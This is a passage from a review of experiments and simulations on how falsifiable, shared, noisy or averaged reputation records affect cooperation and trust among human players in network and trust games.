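In Antonioni and colleagues' experiment, falsification had little effect on overall cooperation. In both treatments, about 60% of subjects cooperated at the start and about 50% at the end. The average true record at the end did not differ significantly either. But with only three groups in one treatment and four in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

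Players in the groups with alterable records split into two kinds. Antonioni and colleagues call about 60% of subjects "reliable" because they bought less than half a unit per round on average, though some of them mostly defected. The other 40%, the "cheaters", mostly bought between half a unit and two units per round. They cooperated much less than the reliable players, but their displayed numbers looked about the same. They usually bought when their true number was 0 or 1 and aimed for a displayed number of about 3, which was enough to avoid attention.

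Cheaters finished with more points than reliable subjects even after paying for their false records. This is because a false record costs the same however many people it deceives, while the gain from defecting grows with the number of cooperating neighbours. The calculation in the table compares players who always display a 3 with one who always cooperates, assuming they all keep the same neighbours.

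| Cooperates in | Cost of displaying a 3 | Cooperating neighbours needed to come out ahead | Extra points per round with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds in 5 | 4 points | 3 | 10.4 |
| 1 round in 5 | 8 points | 4 | 11.2 |
| No rounds | 12 points | 5 | 12 |

Subjects added many links during the game, so they could reach this number of cooperating neighbours. Price also mattered, since very few subjects bought anything in a trial session at 9 points per unit.

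Cheaters earned about as much as the average subject did in the groups with true records, so the reliable subjects bore the cost. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.271 with true records and 0.370 with alterable ones. Total earnings were lower with alterable records, but the difference is significant only if each group's two games are treated as independent.

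Subjects cut a link about 20% of the time in both treatments. They accepted new neighbours more readily when the displayed number was higher, but accepted fewer offers overall when the number might be false, so subjects suspected honest players too. Cheaters used their bought numbers to keep old links and gain new ones.

Most cheaters do not seem to have been opportunistic defectors as defined here, because they lacked a cooperative history. By round 5, the first in which the number reflected only a subject's own moves, cheaters' true records were already significantly worse than those of reliable subjects. They first exploited the reputation of 3 that the experimenters had given them, and later one they had bought. Some may have cooperated for a while before they began to defect and buy reputation, but Antonioni and colleagues sorted subjects by their average purchases over the whole game,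 which hides any such change. The cheaters fit Williamson's idea of opportunism better, since they paid to mislead people.

A follow-up, *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* (Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues, 2018), simulated larger groups and longer games. Half of the simulated players were cheaters, who defected outright 30% of the time and bought units whenever their number fell below their neighbours' average. The other half cooperated more often when their neighbours' displayed numbers were higher, and occasionally bought units too. Over 100 rounds, groups of 500 behaved much like groups of 20, with displayed numbers about half a unit above the true ones.

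The simulation adds little evidence that such a mixture would last among people. Lozano and colleagues set the share of cheaters and their habits to match the experiment, and payoffs did not affect what the simulated players did. The simulation therefore excluded the most obvious way for cooperation to break down, which is for honest players to switch to cheating because it has a higher payoff.

### When everyone learns of a defection

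Reputation can fail to promote cooperation even when records are accurate. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) tested a model by Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie in which shared information makes cooperation easier to sustain. At two American universities, 156 subjects played in groups of six for 40 periods. In each period the computer matched every subject with two of the other five, and subjects could act differently toward each. In one condition they saw only the results of their own games, and in the other they saw the results of every game in the group.

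The payoffs correspond to *g* = *l* = 1. If everyone sees a defection, all five other players can punish it at once, and cooperation in an endless game requires a continuation probability of at least 1/2. If only the victim sees it, the victim must wait to meet the defector again, which happens in 40% of periods. The defector can exploit the others in the meantime, so the required probability rises to 5/7.

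Shared information had no significant effect on cooperation. Cooperation was slightly lower with it in the first experiment and slightly higher in the second, with almost no difference when the results were pooled. Subjects' first moves towards each partner were, if anything, less cooperative with shared information, although fear for their reputation should have made them more cooperative. By periods 30 to 35, average cooperation was about 50% in both conditions of the first experiment and between 28% and 35% in the second.

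The test may have been weak. Two subjects could expect to meet about 16 times in 40 periods, so even without shared information they had good reason to cooperate for most of the game. An earlier experiment by Rapoport and colleagues found about 19 percentage points more cooperation with shared information, although Corten and colleagues point out that Rapoport's team reported no significance tests.

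Corten and colleagues suggest that noise could make shared reputation hurt cooperation instead of helping it. Suppose all six members of a group follow the model's rule and permanently stop cooperating with anyone they have seen defect. If Ann defects on Bob by accident and only Bob sees it, one of the group's 15 relationships ends. If everyone sees it, the other five stop cooperating with Ann. They then see one another's punishments as further defections, and cooperation collapses throughout the group.

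Such a collapse would make some groups with shared information do much worse than others, so Corten and colleagues compared how widely cooperation varied between groups near the end. It varied more with shared information in the second experiment, but the difference was only just significant, and the first experiment showed no reliable difference. They added no noise, so the only accidents were subjects' own mistakes. Subjects could also see whether a defection was a response to an earlier one, which should have limited any collapse. The idea is plausible, but these results do not establish it.

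*Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* also found that gossip did not raise cooperation in an experiment where subjects changed partners and had no public record to consult. Cooperation may have collapsed before useful reputations could form.

### Experiments that vary the quality of records

Researchers have more often varied how much of an accurate record subjects see than how accurate the record is. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* reanalyses nine network experiments that varied the amount. In one by Cuesta and colleagues, which used the same payoffs as the Lausanne experiment, cooperation fell from about 50% to 20% over the game when subjects saw no past moves. It stayed between 50% and 60% when they saw an accurate record of each player's last three or five moves, and the shorter record worked as well as the longer one.

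Besides the Singapore experiment, the clearest test of accuracy is *Will Any Gossip Do?* (Fonseca and Peters, 2017), which used a trust game. Each network had six investors and six agents, who played 15 rounds with changing partners. An investor could send an agent up to 10 units, which the experimenters multiplied by three or six depending on the agent's type, and the agent could return any amount. In three of the four treatments, investors then wrote a message about what had happened.

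In one treatment this message went to the investor who would meet the same agent next. In another, investors received a true summary from the computer instead. In a third, each investor had a 50% chance of unknowingly receiving a message about a different agent. If half of the agents are trustworthy and investors report honestly, the message an investor receives in this third treatment is correct about the current agent 70% of the time.

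Investors told some lies of their own accord, largely to punish agents who had treated them badly, but these lies did not reduce trust or trustworthiness. Misdirected messages reduced both, though both remained higher than in a fourth treatment without messages. Agents may have kept more money because a bad report might never reach the next investor, but they may also have been responding to investors who sent them less. Fonseca and Peters show that an unreliable record can still discourage some exploitation.

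They also cite a 2012 experiment by Pfeiffer and colleagues in which players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma could buy and sell good reputations. Unlike in Lausanne, cooperation was substantially lower, possibly because people who can sell a reputation can profit from it without using it to attract partners.

Recent work on errors in records has mostly been theoretical. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) compares missing observations, fading reputations and three kinds of error. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), accidental defections do harm mainly by giving a player a bad reputation. Some of the rules it examines for judging others sustain cooperation in a group that starts with good reputations, but under the same rules a group that starts with too many bad ones never recovers.

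An experiment in Hamburg suggests that the design of a record can offset some of its noise. Greiff and Paetzel (2016), in *Less sensitive reputation spurs cooperation*, had 180 students play 15 periods with changing partners. In each period they could contribute up to 3 units, and each unit took 1 point from the contributor and gave the partner 3. The two then rated each other with up to ten stars, and these ratings reflected contributions only roughly. In one treatment the next partner saw the latest rating, and in the other the next partner saw the average of the last three.

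Contributions averaged 0.94 units when subjects saw the latest rating and 1.43 when they saw the average. They declined in both treatments but were higher with the average in every period. Subjects responded to each star about twice as strongly when they saw an average, and a bad rating counted for three periods instead of one. Both effects counter the advantage that an occasional defector might gain because an average makes a single bad rating less visible.

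By Greiff and Paetzel's estimates, a player whose rating fell from ten stars to none would lose about 2 points in contributions from partners who saw only the latest rating, and about 4 from partners who saw the average. Contributing nothing instead of 3 units saves 3 points, so a defection that drew the worst rating would have been profitable in the first treatment but not in the second. These estimates are correlations, so the ratings may not have caused the difference in contributions. The average was also less noisy than the latest rating and reflected past ratings for longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of noise and memory. Repeating both treatments with ratings that the computer calculates exactly from contributions would remove the noise and leave only the difference in memory.
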